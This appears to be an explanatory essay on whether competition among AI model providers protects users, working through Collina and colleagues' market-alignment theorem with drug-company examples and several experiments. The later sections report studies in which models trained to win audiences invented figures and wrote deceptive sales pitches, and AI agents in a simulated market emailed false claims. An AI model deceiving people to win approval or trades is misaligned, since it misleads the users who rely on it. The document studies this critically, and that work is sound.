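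Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i. The condition, which Collina and colleagues call market alignment, is that there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In words, some weighted average of the providers' interests must match the user's interests to within ε. No single provider has to come close, and nobody needs to know the weights.

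### Two rival drug companies

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. To put numbers on this, suppose there are two drugs and each patient needs one of them. The doctor values a correct prescription at 10 and a wrong one at 0. Each company shares those values and also gains 30 whenever she prescribes its drug.

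| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| B | A | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25 |

Each company would rather sell its own drug, even to a patient who needs the other one. But the average of the companies' payoffs is always 15 more than the doctor's payoff, because one company's sale is the other's lost sale and the sales bonuses cancel out. The condition therefore holds with c = −15 and ε = 0.

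Now suppose that 60 percent of patients need drug A and the doctor can't tell which. Without useful advice, she prescribes A to everyone and averages 6 per patient, while company A averages 36 and company B 6. If B releases an honest model, the doctor's average rises to 10 and B's to 22, while A's falls to 28. B could do better with a model that helps the doctor a little and steers some of A's patients to drug B, but then A would gain by releasing an honest model.

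The two companies' payoffs always add up to twice the doctor's payoff plus 30. When she gets every prescription right, her payoff is 10 and the companies' total is 50. Otherwise both are lower. Whenever her payoff is below 10, at least one company earns less than it would if an honest model were on the market, so that company has a reason to release one. The general proof uses the same argument with a weighted sum. The mismatch ε can enter once on each side of the comparison, so the user may lose up to 2ε. If her payoffs run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she is at most 0.1 worse off than with a perfectly aligned model.

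The argument works only if the providers respond to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each of whom ignores the other. Two-thirds of the defendants are guilty. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge with no other information would convict everyone. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. After hearing both, the judge reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, no more often than by convicting everyone. The two advocates satisfy the condition exactly, so having advisers with different biases isn't enough.

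### Three versions of the guarantee

When the user can consult every model and then take the best action she can, Collina and colleagues also assume that a perfectly aligned model could show her the best action, given everything that she and the models know. A model that can pass on all its information meets this requirement. Under this assumption, an honest model leads her to the same decisions whichever provider releases it, and in every equilibrium her result is within 2ε of the best possible one.

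Sometimes even an aligned model could give her only rough estimates of how good each action is. Collina and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a user who follows a fixed routine. In every round she honestly reports her estimate μₐ of the value of each action, and at the end she chooses an action with probability proportional to

e^(λ × μₐ)

where λ sets how strongly she favours the better actions. Her information and the models' must also be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. She then loses at most 2ε, plus log(number of actions)/λ for sometimes choosing a worse action, plus an error that shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

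That last error shrinks extremely slowly in the formula. With ten actions, λ at 50 and a 1 percent chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement, one part of the error falls below 0.1 only after about 10²⁹ rounds. Real conversations may converge much sooner than this worst case, but the formula doesn't show that they do.

The guarantee that needs the fewest assumptions is for a user who tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best. Market alignment alone then ensures that, in every equilibrium, her outcome is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her. Deep Funding's prize contest is similar in that the organisers adopt the best entry whole, but they have only a limited number of jury judgments for comparing entries.

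Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the user forms correct beliefs and uses the models optimally. They also assume that providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games. Because each provider commits only once, the theorem doesn't cover providers who learn over many rounds to compete less, as AI sellers do when they keep prices high.

### Testing the condition on ethics, films and opinion polls

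Market alignment could arise by accident if every developer aims at the user's goals but misses in a random direction, because the errors tend to cancel out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many providers are enough for a plain average of their goals to come within ε of the user's. With ten actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 and 95 percent certainty, their formula gives 415 providers. A well-chosen weighted average might need far fewer.

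The experiments testing this used GPT-4.1-mini with 100 versions of a prompt, each standing in for a provider. In the ethics test, the "user" was the same model with the original prompt, which told it to judge 1,000 moral scenarios like an ordinary person with common sense. The best weighted combination of the 100 versions had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than that of the best single version. In the film test, the versions predicted average human ratings. The best combination cut the error by 71 percent when the weights had to add up to 1, and by 75 percent without that constraint.

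When the weights could add up to any total, the best combination used only about 18 of the 100 versions for ethics and 26 for films. A plain average of the film predictions did worse than the best single version. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't involve averaging the models' answers, but an organiser who does average them could get a worse result than the best single model would give.

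The ethics test is easier than a real market because the user and all the providers run on one model, so any bias in that model counts as correct. Collina and colleagues' test on opinion polls avoids this problem by comparing the answers of nine language models with those of real Americans in Pew Research Center surveys. A weighted combination of the models consistently matched individual respondents better than the best single model, and the match generally improved with more models.

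All these tests measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error over every action and state. A combination could fit 999 scenarios well and be badly wrong on the one that an attacker exploits.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the market in which the user picks one model, with up to five or six providers and three sets of payoffs. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's result.

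### Copies, shared biases and payments to stay silent

Collina and colleagues don't analyse fake identities or bribes, but we can extend the drug example to see how their guarantee would hold up.

Suppose company A releases nine more copies of its model under invented names. Any average that includes the copies is still an average of A's interests and B's, so copies can't make a biased market satisfy the condition. A market that already satisfies the condition will still do so, because the condition allows the copies a weight of zero. B still gains by releasing an honest model, and a doctor who tests all eleven models will choose it. In a majority vote, however, A would win with ten of the eleven votes.

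This protection disappears if the doctor can't test every model. If she tries three of the eleven at random, she has a 27 percent chance of finding B's. With 99 copies, the chance drops to 3 percent, and B has much less reason to build an honest model. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), an economic analysis of rival advisers, states a similar assumption, that no adviser can drown out the others with useless messages.

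A bias that every provider shares is harder to deal with. Suppose the two companies pool their patents, so that each gains 30 from any prescription of either drug, and 40 percent of patients need no drug at all. Without advice, the doctor prescribes to everyone, and each company averages 36 per patient. An honest model would reduce that to 28, so neither company releases one, and a hundred more companies with the same interest wouldn't either. Every weighted average of the companies' payoffs exceeds the doctor's payoff by 30 when she prescribes a drug and equals it when she doesn't. The best constant, −15, leaves an ε of 15, which is more than the doctor's whole ten-point scale, so the theorem guarantees her nothing. One insurer that cares about patients and loses 30 on each prescription would fix this, because its loss cancels a company's gain.

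Providers can also pay one another. In the original example, company A might offer B money to keep its honest model off the market. A would gain 8 per patient and B would lose 16, so no payment could satisfy both. A merger would also do no harm here, because the merged company would earn the most when the doctor prescribes correctly.

But suppose each sale of drug A is worth 60 to company A instead of 30. The condition still holds exactly, with a weight of one-third on A and two-thirds on B. If the doctor prescribes A to everyone, A now gains 20 per patient and B still loses only 16. A can pay B 18 per patient to stay silent, and both come out ahead. This payment doesn't affect the condition, which includes only what providers gain from the doctor's actions.

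More competitors make this bribe larger. A third provider that cares only about patients would lose 4 if the doctor prescribed A to everyone. B needs 16, so compensating both would take 20, which is A's entire gain.

### When only one provider has the information

In the theorem, all providers have the same information, so any of them could release the honest model. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example of what can happen when providers have different information. Two drug companies each decide whether to let customers find out if its own drug would work well for them. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for a customer. Half the customers always buy the drug that looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well.

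Each company sells to 25 percent of customers if neither reveals anything, and to 34 percent if both do. But a company that reveals alone sells to 20 percent while its silent rival sells to 40, so both stay silent. Colluding companies would tell customers more than competing ones. If each could also reveal how well the other's drug works, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed to reveal at least as much as collusion, whatever the advisers want, only when each adviser alone can reveal as much as all of them together. Competition can still help in practice. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing advisers who spoke in turn revealed more in total than one adviser did.

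### One model for everyone

A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, February 2026), allows providers to have different information and adds many users with different goals. Each user again picks one provider. The benchmark is now what a perfectly aligned provider could do for that user with only the information the relevant providers have in common.

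If providers can give each user her own version of a model, every user does nearly as well as this benchmark in every equilibrium. Only some of the providers need to satisfy a version of the market alignment condition, so adding providers with other interests doesn't undo the guarantee.

The guarantee can fail completely when each provider must offer the same model to everyone. Suppose two people are each looking for the one right answer among 200. Finding it is worth 1, giving up is worth 0.01 and a blind guess is worth 0.005 on average. One provider gains 1/3 if the first person finds the answer and 2/3 if the second person gives up. The same is true of the other provider with the two people swapped. A provider gets 1/3 if it reveals the answer to both people but 2/3 if both give up, so neither provider reveals it and each person ends up with 0.01.

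With personal versions, one provider would help the first person and the other would help the second. Shared models can also avoid the bad outcome. If both providers already offered honest models, neither could change the outcome by withdrawing its own. But nothing in the market pushes the providers out of the bad equilibrium once they are in it.

Collina and colleagues prove that a stricter condition protects users of shared models if the models can pass on all their information. Each provider's interests must be close to a weighted sum of the users' interests, with no negative weights, so that a provider never gains much from a user's failure. On the opinion-poll data, the fitting error for this condition was about 30 to 40 percent larger than for the weaker one. A single new user can undo the protection. In one example, a provider wants to keep a newcomer uninformed, and the existing user's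 payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

The theorem leaves out a drawback of personalisation. A public test like Chatbot Arena covers only the version of a model that the provider shows to testers, so each user would have to evaluate her own version.

### Models trained to win over an audience

The users in these theorems can work out what each model is worth to them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies competition for an audience that sees only the competing messages. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

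A model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variation called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with the original on new items and used GPT-4o to look for misconduct, which meant unfair or deceptive practices in the sales task and figures that weren't in the source in the other two tasks.

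| Task and model (text feedback) | Win rate above 50% | Misconduct before training | Misconduct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

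Campaign speeches also became more populist, and posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often. El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3 percent gain with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama. The increase in deceptive marketing is also small in absolute terms. They ran the check three times, and in two runs Llama's rate of deceptive pitches was the same before and after training. The near tripling of invented figures in Qwen's social media posts is much stronger evidence.

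The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated people only demographic traits, such as age and income, instead of short biographies, populism and deceptive sales pitches still increased, but invented election figures didn't change on average. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent. This shows that training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that the false claims were the reason.

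These findings don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes a user who knows how each model behaves and can discount its claims accordingly, which El and Zou's simulated buyers couldn't do. One pitch written after training described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The buyers never saw that description or received the case, so the invented detail could only help the seller. The theorem's user would give such a claim no weight. El and Zou suggest that real users might also penalise made-up information.

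The sellers' interests are different too. El and Zou rewarded their models only for being chosen. If the drug companies cared only about sales, their average payoff would be 15 whichever drug the doctor prescribed and whatever the patient needed. No weighted average of the companies' interests would then resemble the doctor's, so the theorem would not apply. If half the patients needed each drug, each company would sell to half of them whether the doctor was well informed or chose by tossing a coin, so neither would have a reason to inform her.

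Being able to check a claim may not be enough either. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* examined 2,583 emails between AI agents representing different parties in a simulated market. It classified 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims. These claims persisted even though the agents could have checked them. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when their stock was low or after receiving one themselves. More capable models were no less likely to send or receive them.

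An institution can make false claims unprofitable by checking some of them and punishing sellers it catches. Suppose false claims win a seller 56 of every 100 buyers instead of 50, and the institution has a 5 percent chance of catching them. The penalty must then exceed the value of 120 sales.
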